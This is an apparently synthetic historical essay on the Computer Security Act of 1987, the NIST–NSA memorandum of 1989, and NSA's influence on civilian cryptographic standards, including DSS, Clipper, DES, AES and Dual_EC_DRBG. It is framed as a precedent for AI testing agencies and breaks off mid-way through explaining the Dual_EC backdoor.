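# The Computer Security Act of 1987 and the NIST–NSA Split as a Precedent for AI Testing Agencies

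## 1984 to 1988: Congress gives civilian computer security to NIST rather than NSA

The Computer Security Act of 1987 (the 1987 Act) made a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), responsible for security standards on the United States federal government's unclassified computers. The other contender was the National Security Agency (NSA), a military intelligence agency in the Defense Department. President Ronald Reagan signed the Act on 8 January 1988, and NBS, part of the Commerce Department, became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later that year. The question of which agency should be responsible arose again in 2026, when an executive order gave NSA a central role in testing AI models alongside NIST's own testing centre.

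### The two agencies

NBS had the older claim to civilian computers. The Brooks Act of 1965, written by Representative Jack Brooks of Texas, made the Commerce Department the focal point for federal computer standards, and NBS did the technical work. NBS opened a computer security programme in 1973, according to *Information Security and Privacy*, a study by Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment. The programme led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published encryption method that federal agencies used for unclassified information and banks used for money transfers.

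NSA intercepts foreign communications and breaks the codes that protect them, and it also protects the US government's own secrets. Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1999), the agency's in-house history, describes how Lieutenant General William Odom, who became director in 1985, drew up six goals for the agency, all about intercepting and reading signals. Harry Daniels, a senior official, objected that the list left out the protection of information, so Odom struck one of his six and added five from Daniels. Staff then had orders both to keep "a large U.S. lead in cryptanalytic capabilities", meaning code-breaking, and to help industry build more trustworthy computers.

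An agency that both breaks codes and protects communications can face a conflict when it writes security standards for others. Its protective side would want to fix a flaw in a widely used product, but its code-breakers could use the flaw if a foreign government had bought the same product. Outsiders have to trust that the agency has disclosed the weaknesses it knows about, and secrecy makes that hard to check. But code-breakers also know better than anyone how codes fail. Congress in the 1980s relied on NSA's skill and distrusted its secrecy, though legislators worried more about who would control unclassified information than about deliberately weak standards.

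### Directive 145 and the Poindexter policy

In 1976, the Ford administration ordered NSA to help secure private communications because it feared that Soviet interception of private networks was harming the economy as well as national security (Aftergood, 2012, *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications*). Reagan went much further on 17 September 1984 with National Security Decision Directive 145 (Directive 145), which needed no vote in Congress. The directive's text, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), cites foreign espionage as the main reason: other nations were already exploiting electronic systems on a large scale, and pieces of unclassified information could reveal secrets when combined.

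There are two accounts of where the directive came from. According to Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, as summarised in Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016), it followed Reagan's viewing of *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a young hacker, after which he asked advisers whether such a thing could really happen. Clinton Brooks, a special assistant to NSA's director (not to be confused with the congressman), wrote in a later internal memo that "in 1984 NSA engineered" the directive through the Reagan administration. He said it made NSA's director responsible for the security of all US information systems and removed NBS from the work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act and quotes it in *Computer Security Act of 1987*. The two accounts may both be true, since NSA could have drafted the directive in response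 to Reagan's question. Brooks had no evident reason to invent his agency's role, but he overstated the directive's effect, since NBS kept a subordinate role.

The chain of command makes that role clear. A Steering Group of cabinet members, under the national security adviser, oversaw policy. Below it, a committee of agency representatives wrote the operating rules. An assistant secretary of defense chaired the committee, and NSA staff served as its secretariat. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the report that accompanied the later bill, counted 12 defense and intelligence members on this committee and 10 civilian ones. The Secretary of Defense put the rules into effect. The Director of NSA acted for him as "National Manager", with authority to "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipments" in the field.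 NBS could still issue security standards for public use, but only with the Steering Group's approval.

Directive 145 also required agencies to protect "sensitive, but unclassified" information if its loss could harm the national security interest. Reagan ordered the government only to encourage, advise and, where appropriate, help private companies. He also barred the National Manager from examining another department's facilities without that department head's consent.

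On 29 October 1986 the national security adviser, Admiral John Poindexter, widened the category of sensitive information. Under his *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications* (1986), harm to national security "or other Federal Government interests" was enough to make information sensitive. The list of those interests was open-ended and included "economic, human, financial, industrial, agricultural, technological, and law enforcement information". Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of NBS, told Congress that the definition covered any data worth spending money on.

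EPIC says this policy extended NSA's authority to non-government computers. That goes beyond the text, which applied to federal agencies and their contractors and let agency heads decide what was sensitive. But agency heads were also to consider the National Manager's guidance on what adversaries were targeting. And a company with government data on its machines could not be sure how far the policy applied.

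### The hearings

Witnesses before Congress largely agreed that federal computers were insecure but disagreed about who should fix the problem. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, surveyed 25 systems in 17 civilian agencies in 1985 and found all of them vulnerable. Only five had the minimum safeguards, and only two provided adequate training.

The administration's case for NSA began with the agency's expertise. Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense who chaired the committee under Directive 145, appeared with NSA officials who stressed the agency's experience and the lack of coordination elsewhere. David Pronko, whose company sold encryption devices to military and private customers, found NSA "more methodical" and NBS rather "laissez faire". Even Kammer conceded that NSA had technical skills that NBS lacked and was unlikely to acquire. GAO was also fairly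 supportive at first. In its June 1985 statement, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*, GAO called the directive a positive step, but by October it was complaining that the White House had not divided responsibilities between the Defense Department and the civilian agencies.

Odom's main objection to the bill was duplication. He told the House in February 1987 that NBS would take on much of what NSA was already doing, leaving the government with one programme for defence computers and another for civilian ones. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, expected this one to cost NBS $4 million to $5 million a year. It expected planning and training across the government to add $20 million to $25 million in 1988 and $15 million to $20 million a year after that. Much of the later cost was for about 250 civilian specialists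 to evaluate systems and train others, which gives Odom's complaint some support. The office did not compare what the work would cost at each agency. Its estimate for NBS also assumed continued help from the Defense Department's computer security centre, which NSA ran, so it did not show what a civilian programme would cost without NSA.

The foreign threat was harder to assess. Studies by the American Bar Association and the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services pointed to federal employees who abused access they already had. Representative George Brown made the same point in June 1986, in a statement attached to the CIA's *Update on Computer Security Legislation* (1986). Training and ordinary management controls do more than cryptography to stop a dishonest clerk, which favoured NBS. But these studies counted only discovered frauds, and a foreign service that secretly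 copies data takes no money, so it would rarely appear in such a count.

Much of the opposition was about secrecy. "NSA has a propensity and a tendency to classify everything," Jack Brooks testified. CAFE's *The Basement of the White House* places his attack on Directive 145 within a wider campaign against Reagan's use of such directives. Representative Dan Glickman of Kansas, the bill's sponsor, objected that the White House could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by calling a regulation a national security directive. The inspector general of Health and Human Services, the largest civilian agency, said that he had not seen the directive and had no part in drafting it, although a former Treasury official recalled inviting every agency to the meetings. Latham replied that cabinet-level civilians sat at the top of the structure. That was true, but the Director of NSA, who sat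 below them, held the day-to-day power to approve standards.

Database companies feared for their business. Jack Simpson, president of Mead Data Central, which sold the NEXIS news database, saw no "magical transformation" when unclassified material went into a computer. He argued that if anyone could read it on paper, it was no more dangerous on a screen. Banks were concerned about DES, which NSA had announced it would not recertify after 1988. A BankAmerica manager said this was already slowing work on the security of electronic payments. Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that NSA had no public charter, so citizens would have no way to overturn its decisions about what was sensitive. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers opposed limits on unclassified scientific exchange, and its witness thought the bill's own definition of sensitive information was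 also too broad.

### From training bill to law

Glickman's first bill, in June 1985, dealt mainly with security training. The House Government Operations Committee, where Brooks was a senior figure, then turned it into a civilian alternative to Directive 145. NSA fought the bill, and the CIA memo of 9 June 1986 describes its strategy as "one of delay in the hope that time will run out". The bill failed at the end of that Congress, when it did not get the two-thirds vote it needed under a fast-track procedure.

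Glickman reintroduced his bill on 6 January 1987. Opposition to Poindexter's policy helped him this time, and on 16 March Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, rescinded the policy after negotiations with the committees handling the bill. In May the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), James Miller, offered the administration's support on the agreed terms that NSA's guidelines would be advisory and that the Commerce Department could depart from them where civilian agencies had different needs. The House passed the bill on 22 June and the Senate on 21 December.

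The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology believed Directive 145 could be read to give the national security community "too great a role" in civilian standards. The administration had promised to address the problem, but the committee still wanted a remedy in law. It intended the bill to cancel the directive's authority over systems with only unclassified information.

### The provisions of the 1987 Act

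As enacted, U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) divides standard-setting between NBS and the Secretary of Commerce. NBS writes standards and guidelines for keeping sensitive information secure and private in a cost-effective way. They cover federal computers, including those that contractors or state agencies run on the government's behalf. It submits its work to the Secretary with advice on which standards should be compulsory. The Secretary then issues the standards and guidelines and decides which are compulsory. Agencies may adopt stricter rules, and the Secretary may waive a compulsory standard if compliance would harm an agency's mission or cause the agency a large financial loss that savings elsewhere in the government do not offset.

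NSA's role is advisory. NBS "shall draw upon" NSA's technical guidelines, but only to the extent that NBS determines they suit the protection of sensitive information. However, Congress also gave NSA influence by requiring NBS to coordinate closely with it and, as far as feasible, to keep civilian standards compatible with those for classified systems. NSA also receives a copy of each agency's security plan for comment.

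The Act defines sensitive information as unclassified information whose loss, misuse, or unauthorised access or modification could harm the national interest, the conduct of federal programmes or the privacy of individuals. This is not much narrower than Poindexter's definition. GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), testimony on the bill from that February, warned of "overzealous categorization" and asked for an explicit statement that public access under the Freedom of Information Act would not change. Congress included one in section 8, which bars agencies from using the 1987 Act as a ground for withholding records, or for controlling information that is privately owned or already public. The label therefore triggers protection against theft and tampering but does not make information secret, as the database companies had feared it would.

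The law exempts what officials now call national security systems: computers used for intelligence, cryptology related to national security, military command or weapons, and others critical to military and intelligence missions. Routine administrative computers, such as one that runs the Pentagon's payroll, do not qualify for this exemption. A separate exclusion covers any system that operates at all times under the rules for classified information, even if it sometimes handles unclassified work. The House committee did not want operators of these systems to have to follow two sets of rules.

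The 1987 Act let the President disapprove or modify a standard if he found this to be in the public interest, but he could not delegate the power. He had to notify the House Government Operations Committee and the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee promptly, and publish a notice in the Federal Register. The Secretary of Commerce then had to withdraw or change the standard immediately. Under Directive 145, the Director of NSA could withhold approval without telling the public. Under the Act, NSA had to persuade the President himself to overturn a standard that the Secretary had issued and would not withdraw, and Congress would be told. The Act required no such notice if NSA persuaded NBS to change a draft.

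The remaining duties fell mostly on the agencies. Each had six months to identify which of its systems held sensitive information and a year to write a security plan for each one, proportionate to the harm a breach could do. OMB could reject a plan. Agencies also had to give everyone who managed, used or operated their computers periodic security training based on NBS guidelines and regulations from the government's personnel office.

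Finally, Congress created a Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board. The Secretary of Commerce appoints its chairman and twelve other members. Four of the twelve come from the computer and telecommunications industry, four are outside experts who do not work for equipment makers, and four are federal officials, including at least one from NSA. The board advises NBS and the Secretary but cannot block a standard. It also reports its findings to OMB, the Director of NSA and Congress.

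The White House did not replace Directive 145 until July 1990, when a new directive limited the NSA director's role as National Manager to national security systems, as the Office of Technology Assessment recounts. By then NBS, renamed NIST, had already had to settle how it would work with NSA, whose skills it could not match. The two agencies did this in a March 1989 memorandum of understanding.

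## 1989 and 1990: the NIST–NSA memorandum and the objections to it

Vice Admiral W. O. Studeman, the director of NSA, signed the 1989 memorandum on 23 March 1989, and Raymond Kammer signed for NIST the next day. Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996) reprints the text with both dates. Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, had told Congress two years earlier that NSA had skills his own agency lacked. The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989) briefly reported the signing and described it as a step towards better protection of federal computers. Less than six weeks after the signing, a House subcommittee held a hearing on whether NIST had given back authority that Congress had only just assigned to it.

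### The terms

Much of the memorandum repeats the 1987 Act. NIST would still decide how far NSA's technical guidelines suited civilian computers, and NSA promised to help when NIST asked. Either agency could leave the agreement on six months' written notice. The dispute was over a few clauses that went further than the Act. The memorandum's full text is in an appendix to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994).

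The most important of these clauses created a Technical Working Group of six federal employees. Each agency chose three, and the memorandum did not say how to break a tie. NIST's deputy director or NSA's deputy director for information security could refer any issue of mutual interest to the group, which then had 14 days to report on its progress. The group also had to review "all matters regarding technical systems security techniques to be developed" for protecting sensitive information, before any public disclosure, to ensure that they were consistent with national security.

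If the agencies could not settle an issue of this kind within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce. From there it could go through the National Security Council to the President. Neither agency could act on the issue until someone resolved it, and the Secretaries and the President had no time limit for doing so.

NSA's National Computer Security Center rated commercial computer systems against published criteria known as the Orange Book, and under the memorandum NIST agreed to accept these ratings without further evaluation. NSA would "conduct or initiate" research on cryptography, telecommunications security, trustworthy computers and ways of identifying users. The memorandum listed no such research for NIST, which had to request NSA's help on all matters related to cryptographic algorithms. The agencies would exchange research plans every year and project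 updates every quarter. NSA would also assess foreign intelligence threats to federal computers whenever an agency or contractor asked.

### How a disputed standard would fare

Suppose NIST wants to publish an encryption standard for civilian agencies, and NSA fears that foreign governments will adopt it, which would make their messages harder to read.

Under the 1987 Act, NIST asks NSA for advice but may reject it. NIST develops each standard, usually with public involvement from an early stage, and sends it to the Secretary of Commerce, who issues it. NSA can object throughout, but its last resort is to appeal to the President, who must notify two congressional committees if he disapproves the standard.

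Under the memorandum, NIST had to bring its plan to the Technical Working Group before telling the public. If NSA's three members objected, the work stopped. After 60 days NIST could appeal to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense, but the Secretary of Commerce could not restart the project alone. If the Secretary of Defense sided with NSA, the dispute went to the President or remained unresolved. Under the Act, NSA had to persuade the President to stop a standard, but the memorandum shifted the burden to NIST, which had to persuade him to let one begin.

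Congress may also not learn that NIST had proposed a standard. If NIST gives up, or if the President agrees with NSA, the Secretary issues no standard for the President to disapprove, so the duty to notify the committees never arises. NSA's influence thus began at an earlier stage than under Directive 145, which had required Commerce to submit its standards to other agencies just before issuing them.

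As the Office of Technology Assessment reported, the memorandum gave NSA the power to delay or appeal NIST research that might lead to a standard NSA opposed. EPIC overstates this when it says the memorandum "purported to transfer back to NSA the authority given to NIST", because NSA gained no power to write civilian standards or to order NIST to abandon one. Even so, Congress had tried to prevent this sort of arrangement. In 1987 the House Government Operations Committee considered proposals that would have forced NBS to use technical guidelines written by NSA, and objected that NBS would then be responsible for the programme only "on the surface".

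### GAO's objections and the agencies' replies

Milton Socolar, special assistant to the head of GAO, testified at the House hearing on 4 May 1989 that NIST appeared to have granted NSA more than the consultative role in the Act (Socolar 1989, *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*). Kammer and Studeman answered him for the two agencies in a joint letter of 22 December to the Government Operations Committee's chairman, John Conyers, and its senior Republican, Frank Horton. Committee staff told Commerce officials at a meeting on 3 January 1990 that they were still dissatisfied. Robert Mosbacher, the Secretary of Commerce, sent a further reply on 28 February.

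Socolar was mainly concerned about the working group and the route of appeal above it. He thought they invited the President to reject a standard before the Secretary had issued it, and without telling Congress. At the hearing, Socolar reported NIST's reply, which was that the words "to be developed" meant the group would review only proposed research projects in new areas and would have no power to approve standards. NIST also said that NSA had given compelling national security reasons for wanting to settle problems before a project started. Socolar answered that NSA could still hold up research that NIST thought justified, and that Commerce would have to go to the President to get past it.

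NIST's reading limited NSA's influence only slightly, because a standard that NIST cannot research will never reach the Secretary. In their December letter, Kammer and Studeman said that appeals would cover only a narrow class of national security issues, particularly in cryptography. They compared the procedure to ordinary budget talks with the White House, which could also end a project. They added that Commerce would "under no circumstances" take a step that might harm national security while a technical dispute remained open. They intended this assurance to show that Commerce had given nothing up, but it also allowed NSA to stop a project by keeping a dispute open.

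NSA had a better argument, which its official Clinton Brooks put to the Office of Technology Assessment in 1994. If NSA waited until NIST announced a proposed standard, he said, the technology would already be "out". Foreign governments that had read about a method would still know it after a President withdrew the standard. This is a weakness in the Act's procedure. However, Congress had made no exception for civilian cryptography, and the agencies created one by agreement instead of asking Congress to amend the law.

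Committee staff complained in January that the group was delaying NIST's work and had taken up matters with no special bearing on national security. Mosbacher replied that the group was free to discuss any technical subject of interest to both agencies, and that the national security limit applied only to appeals. Conyers had also asked for all documents on the topics the group had discussed. Mosbacher suggested leaving that request until Conyers had met the deputy secretary, Thomas Murrin.

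Socolar did not object to NSA's planned research, but he worried that the memorandum listed none for NIST, which raised doubts about whether NIST's programme would be as comprehensive as Congress intended. Kammer and Studeman said they had described only the areas where the agencies worked together, and that NIST already did significant research and would continue to do so. Committee staff then objected that NSA could start research meant solely for civilian systems. Mosbacher thought such projects would be rare, since most security techniques work the same way whatever information a computer holds.

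Socolar also feared that accepting NSA's product ratings would lead NIST to give up its own evaluations. The agencies had a good answer. Computer makers had not wanted their products tested twice, and Senator William Roth had told the Senate in December 1987 that NBS had assured him they would not be. The Act also allowed agencies to use stricter standards than the Secretary's. Kammer and Studeman added that NIST's own standards did not have to match NSA's criteria.

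But NIST did not develop an alternative. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) found that NIST had neither written evaluation criteria for civilian agencies nor evaluated commercial products using criteria written by others. The council's committee noted that NIST had agreed not to compete with the Orange Book, but it also blamed a lack of money. Meanwhile, NSA was cutting back its evaluation centre and focusing on the national security community's needs, so the ratings were becoming less useful to everyone else.

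Socolar's remaining objection was to NSA's threat assessments. He could not tell how they fitted with NIST's responsibility under the Act for studying the vulnerabilities of civilian computers. Kammer and Studeman said that NIST would study weaknesses in general, while NSA would judge whether a foreign intelligence service could exploit them. Committee staff wanted agencies to go through NIST when they asked for NSA's help. Mosbacher refused, saying NIST lacked the expertise to judge whether an agency needed an assessment. But a year later, NIST (1991) issued a bulletin telling agencies to direct inquiries about unclassified systems to NIST first, much as the staff had wanted.

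Socolar qualified his criticism by noting that the memorandum did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce. He thought its wording might matter less than how the agencies behaved, and that NIST and the Secretary might yet "exercise strong control" over their responsibilities. He still wanted the agencies to write any clarifications into the memorandum itself. They attached their December letter to it but left its clauses unchanged.

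The lack of appeals under the memorandum could mean that the agencies worked well together, or that NIST dropped its plans whenever NSA objected. Mosbacher reported in February 1990 that neither agency had yet used the appeals process. In June 1992 NSA wrote to Joe Abernathy, a *Houston Chronicle* reporter, that the memorandum gave it no veto, and noted that NIST's director had not referred a single issue to the White House since taking office in 1990. *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy 1992) reproduces the reply in full. Officials from both agencies later told the Office of Technology Assessment that the President had not used his power under the Act to disapprove standards either, which they took as a sign of a good working relationship. The records of the Digital Signature Standard, which the working group began to discuss in May 1989, are better evidence of which explanation is right.

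### Why NIST accepted these terms

NIST had very few people working on computer security. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it had the equivalent of 17 full-time staff and an appropriation of $1.0 million in the 1988 fiscal year. In 1989, the first full year under the Act, the staff grew to 33 and the appropriation to $2.7 million. The appropriation did not reach $4 million a year, the low end of the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, until 1994.

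NSA's budget and staff numbers were secret, so an exact comparison with NIST is not possible. But NIST's programme was small compared with the private foundation that the National Research Council's committee proposed to set security principles, do research and evaluate products. The committee estimated that the foundation would cost $15 million to $20 million a year. NIST had about $3.5 million in 1990, including money from other agencies.

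NIST also relied on the Defense Department for some of that money. *The National Institute for Standards and Technology Computer Security Division* (2004) reports that other agencies supplied a quarter of NIST's computer security budget in 1989 and 37% in 1990. The Office of Technology Assessment, whose figures differ slightly, reported that most of this outside money came from the Defense Department. The 2004 paper was a plea for more funding by the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board, which the 1987 Act created and Congress later renamed. The board warned that payments from other agencies were unpredictable and served the needs of the agency that paid.

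The memorandum had clear attractions for an agency in this position. NIST could use NSA's research and product ratings without paying to duplicate them. It could also find out early whether a technique would cause trouble for intelligence agencies or the police. NSA officials later said this was one of NIST's own reasons for wanting the arrangement. The Act already required NIST to coordinate closely with NSA.

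The same shortage made it harder for NIST to disagree with NSA. Congress had made NIST responsible for civilian standards without giving it enough money to do the work alone. The working group had three members from each side, but NIST had few specialists of its own to test a claim that a technique was dangerous, and NSA could keep the evidence for such a claim classified. The National Research Council concluded that NIST's relations with NSA had not given it "the scope to act with substantial independence".

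### The joint review of security plans

Under the memorandum, NIST and NSA jointly reviewed the security plans that the Act required from every federal agency. This was their most extensive early work together, and it had little to do with cryptography. GAO then examined 22 of the plans, from 10 civilian agencies, to see what had resulted from them.

GAO's *Computer Security* (1990), published that May, found that the exercise had done little to strengthen security. Officials said it had only made managers more aware of security. Agencies had lacked the information, guidance and resources to plan well, and had made little progress in installing the planned safeguards. GAO attributed this mainly to tight budgets and weak management support. In July it told Congress that agencies treated the plans as a reporting requirement rather than a way to manage security. GAO's *Impact of the Governmentwide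 Computer Security Planning and Review Process* (1990) also describes the comments from NIST and NSA as general and of limited use for specific problems.

NIST, NSA and OMB had already issued new draft guidance in January 1990. In 1991 and 1992 they visited agencies and judged that the visits had raised managers' awareness, the same modest benefit that officials had seen in the plans. NSA's technical skill could do little about the problems GAO had found, because an agency with no money for safeguards, or with managers who did not care about them, would gain little from expert comments on its plan.

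### National Security Directive 42

Directive 145 was still formally in force when the agencies signed the memorandum. In June 1989 the national security adviser acknowledged in a letter to Conyers that policies issued under the directive no longer applied to the civilian systems covered by the Act. President George H. W. Bush formalized the change in July 1990 with National Security Directive 42 (Directive 42), which remained in force until its repeal in 2026. Directive 42 was classified, but the National Security Council released part of it in April 1992 after Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

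Directive 42 kept much of the old structure but applied it only to national security systems, including those that contractors ran for the government. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of NSA kept their roles for those systems, and a new interagency committee set policy. The directive also required the Director of NSA to coordinate with NIST in accordance with the 1987 Act. NSA could continue programmes it had begun under Directive 145, but not on civilian systems.

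The National Research Council thought that the Act and the directive together had greatly reduced the influence of NSA's evaluation centre on businesses and civilian agencies. But Directive 42 left the 1989 memorandum in place, and NIST and NSA had not amended its clauses when the Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1994. The directive settled whose computers NSA could make rules for, but the Technical Working Group dealt with security techniques, so NIST still had to show NSA its plans for new civilian techniques before making them public.

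## 1991 to 2016: how NSA's role affected civilian cryptographic standards

Critics of the 1989 memorandum feared that NSA would use its early view of NIST's plans to stop or weaken civilian standards. Over the next 25 years, their fears proved partly correct. NSA's objections kept NIST from proposing a standard for public-key encryption, and NSA very probably planted a secret weakness in a random-number generator that NIST approved in 2006. But NSA had also helped make DES, the 1977 encryption standard, harder to break, and the cipher that replaced DES is widely trusted.

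### The Digital Signature Standard

A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Related mathematics lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key for encrypting their messages. RSA, a commercial method named after its three inventors, could do both, and its use for setting up secret keys worried NSA and the FBI.

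NIST first invited proposals for a public-key standard in 1982 but dropped the project at NSA's request, according to a NIST memo cited in GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993). NIST tried again in May 1989 through the Technical Working Group. The group's NIST members wanted one public algorithm for both signatures and key exchange, and they preferred RSA. NSA took seven months to brief them on its work, excluded RSA, and developed its own algorithm, which worked only for signatures.

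Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility sued NIST for its records of these talks. The group's lawyer, David Sobel, quoted the records in *New NIST/NSA Revelations*, a 1993 statement on EPIC's website. In March 1990, NSA gave NIST a classified proposal for the algorithm and a top-secret paper explaining the choice. Only senior NIST officials with the right clearance could read the paper, and only at NSA. In July, NIST's members told their director that after 18 meetings in 13 months, further discussion would achieve little. A NIST memo that October left some patent questions for later, if "we ever get our NSA problem settled".

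The Office of Technology Assessment's *Evolution of the Digital Signature Standard* (1994) reports that Clinton Brooks of NSA objected that these papers gave a false picture, because NIST's management and NSA had agreed on developing a signature standard. NIST's managers may well have accepted a plan that their technical staff disliked. But GAO found that the two agencies had disagreed about key exchange at several meetings. NIST never used the appeals process despite these disagreements, so the lack of appeals is weak evidence that the agencies agreed.

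NIST also gave way to NSA on a standard for generating DES keys that attackers could not guess. In 1989 it asked NSA to help with the standard. According to a NIST memo, NSA's chief concern was that private companies would end up with better security. NSA refused to help, and NIST did not develop the standard.

When NIST proposed the Digital Signature Standard (DSS) in August 1991, it did not mention that NSA had designed the algorithm, and it admitted this only after a lawsuit. The proposal also fixed the modulus, a large number whose size determines how hard it is to forge a signature, at 512 bits. Public comments ran 90 to 13 against the standard. GAO told a House subcommittee in May 1992 that the protection was so weak it doubted "any practical purpose would be served" by making agencies use the standard. NIST then raised the maximum to 1,024 bits. The advisory board created by the 1987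 Act asked for a national review of cryptography before the Secretary of Commerce approved the standard, but he approved it in May 1994 while that review was still under way.

NIST chose the DSS because it wanted a standard that anyone could use without paying the royalties that RSA's owners would have charged. Lynn McNulty, who ran NIST's computer security work, insisted that NIST had made the final decision and pointed out that NSA had approved the DSS for some classified data. In a 1992 reply to the reporter Joe Abernathy, NSA described a trial of the DSS on military command messages, which would have been reckless if NSA knew the algorithm was broken.

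Outsiders never found a backdoor in the algorithm, but it failed commercially. Almost all private companies chose RSA, Microsoft security manager Steven Lipner recalled in a report for *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. By 1998, NIST was preparing to let agencies use RSA and other alternatives, according to Route Fifty's *NIST eyes signature revision* (1998). NSA's influence had caused years of delay for civilian agencies and left them without a standard method of exchanging keys.

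### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen with a court order. NSA designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it classified. Skipjack's 80-bit key made it stronger than DES, which had a 56-bit key.

Each chip had a permanent "unit key", and two government agencies, one of them NIST, each held half of the information needed to recover it. Matt Blaze, who was then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that before a call, the chips exchanged a Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the key for that call, encrypted with the unit key. Police with a court order could obtain both halves, open the field and decrypt the call.

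NSA had offered this technique in 1990 to NIST, which turned it down because it wanted a public algorithm that could also run in software. The President then directed the Commerce Department to write a standard for NSA's technique anyway. Elected leadership settled the dispute, as the 1987 Act intended for conflicts over national security. But the government did not ask for public comments until June 1993, more than three years after NSA had begun the work.

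In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Blaze described a flaw he had found without seeing the secret Skipjack cipher. A receiving chip would decrypt a call only if its access field passed a 16-bit checksum, so a user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. Skipjack would still encrypt the call, but the police would find no usable key in the field.

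NIST replied that the system had met its basic design objective and stressed that private use was voluntary (*NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, 1994). The secret design process had either missed or accepted a flaw that one outsider could find. The flaw did not expose anyone's calls, so it was not evidence that NSA had weakened Skipjack. Companies and some members of Congress opposed the scheme, and by the early 2000s the government had abandoned it.

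### DES and AES

NSA's earlier work on DES had both strengthened and weakened the cipher. IBM, which submitted the original design in 1974, shortened the key on NSA's advice and withheld some of the design criteria at NSA's request. The final version also had new S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data. Nobody explained the change, and cryptographers suspected a trapdoor, a secret way to defeat the encryption.

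Years later, academic researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, which breaks a cipher by tracking how small differences between messages affect the encrypted results. They found that the new S-boxes resisted it. Lipner wrote that IBM's original cipher, despite its 128-bit key, would have been considerably weaker than a 56-bit key implies against an attacker who knew the technique. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who also reported to the Visiting Committee, credited NSA with suggesting the improvement.

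The short key is harder to defend. Felten says the initial proposal used a 64-bit key. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so cutting the key to 56 bits made the search 256 times easier. Senate investigators concluded in 1978 that NSA had acted properly and that the key was more than adequate for commercial use. Lipner noted that a shorter key suited the chips of the 1970s, but Felten knew of no technical reason for it and thought a 64-bit version would have run just as fast. By the mid-1990s, attackers with enough computing power could try every key.

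NIST did not always follow NSA's advice on DES. In 1987 NSA recommended restricting DES to electronic financial transactions, but NIST renewed the standard the next year without that limit. NSA also corrected a mistake of its own. In 1994 it found a flaw in a hash function (a method of condensing a message before signing) that it had designed for NIST, and NIST announced a repair.

To replace DES, NIST held an open competition. In 1997 it invited anyone to submit a cipher, and it accepted 15 entries and let cryptographers around the world attack them in public. NSA tested how the five finalists performed in hardware and gave NIST its views. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgian cryptographers, and in 2001 issued it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Governments have since also used AES for classified data.

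Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the 2014 review, called NIST's work on this competition outstanding. The competition also made up for NIST's shortage of specialists, since hundreds of outsiders did much of the analysis. NSA could still contribute its knowledge, but NIST did not have to rely on NSA's judgment of a cipher's strength.

### FISMA replaces the 1987 Act

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) replaced the 1987 Act but kept its division of authority, including the exemption for national security systems. NIST must still consult NSA and other agencies to avoid conflicting standards. Congress kept both the division and the coordination with NSA when it revised the law in 2014.

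NIST and NSA replaced their 1989 memorandum in 2010, after NIST had adopted its most damaging standard under the old terms. The new memorandum still required the Technical Working Group to review civilian security techniques before NIST made them public. However, as Felten noted, the review clause no longer sent disputes to the Secretaries or stopped work until they were resolved.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

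Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers, mainly for keys. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long stream of numbers. It keeps a secret number, its state, which it updates each time it produces output. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all later output. This matters because a secure web connection sends some of the output openly and uses more of it to make secret keys.

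Dual_EC_DRBG is a generator based on an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation. There is a rule for adding points, and for a point P and a whole number n, nP is the sum of n copies of P. Computers can calculate nP quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to find n from P and nP on a curve of the size used here.

The standard supplies two fixed points, P and Q. Write x(A) for the x-coordinate of a point A, and s₀ for the starting state. The generator then works as follows:

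1. It calculates a new state, s₁ = x(s₀P).
2. It calculates a number for output, r₁ = x(s₁Q).
3. It drops the first 16 of the 256 bits of r₁ and releases the other 240, or 30 bytes.
4. For more output, it repeats the process from s₁, so that s₂ = x(s₁P) and r₂ = x(s₂Q).

An ordinary observer who sees r₁ cannot find s₁, because that would mean undoing the multiplication by Q. But there is always some number d for which P = dQ. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how someone who knows d can use it:

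1. The attacker takes 30 bytes of output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits.
2. For each one, the curve's equation gives a point R with that x-coordinate, if such a point exists. For the correct guess, R is s₁Q or its mirror image, which has the same x-coordinate and works equally well.
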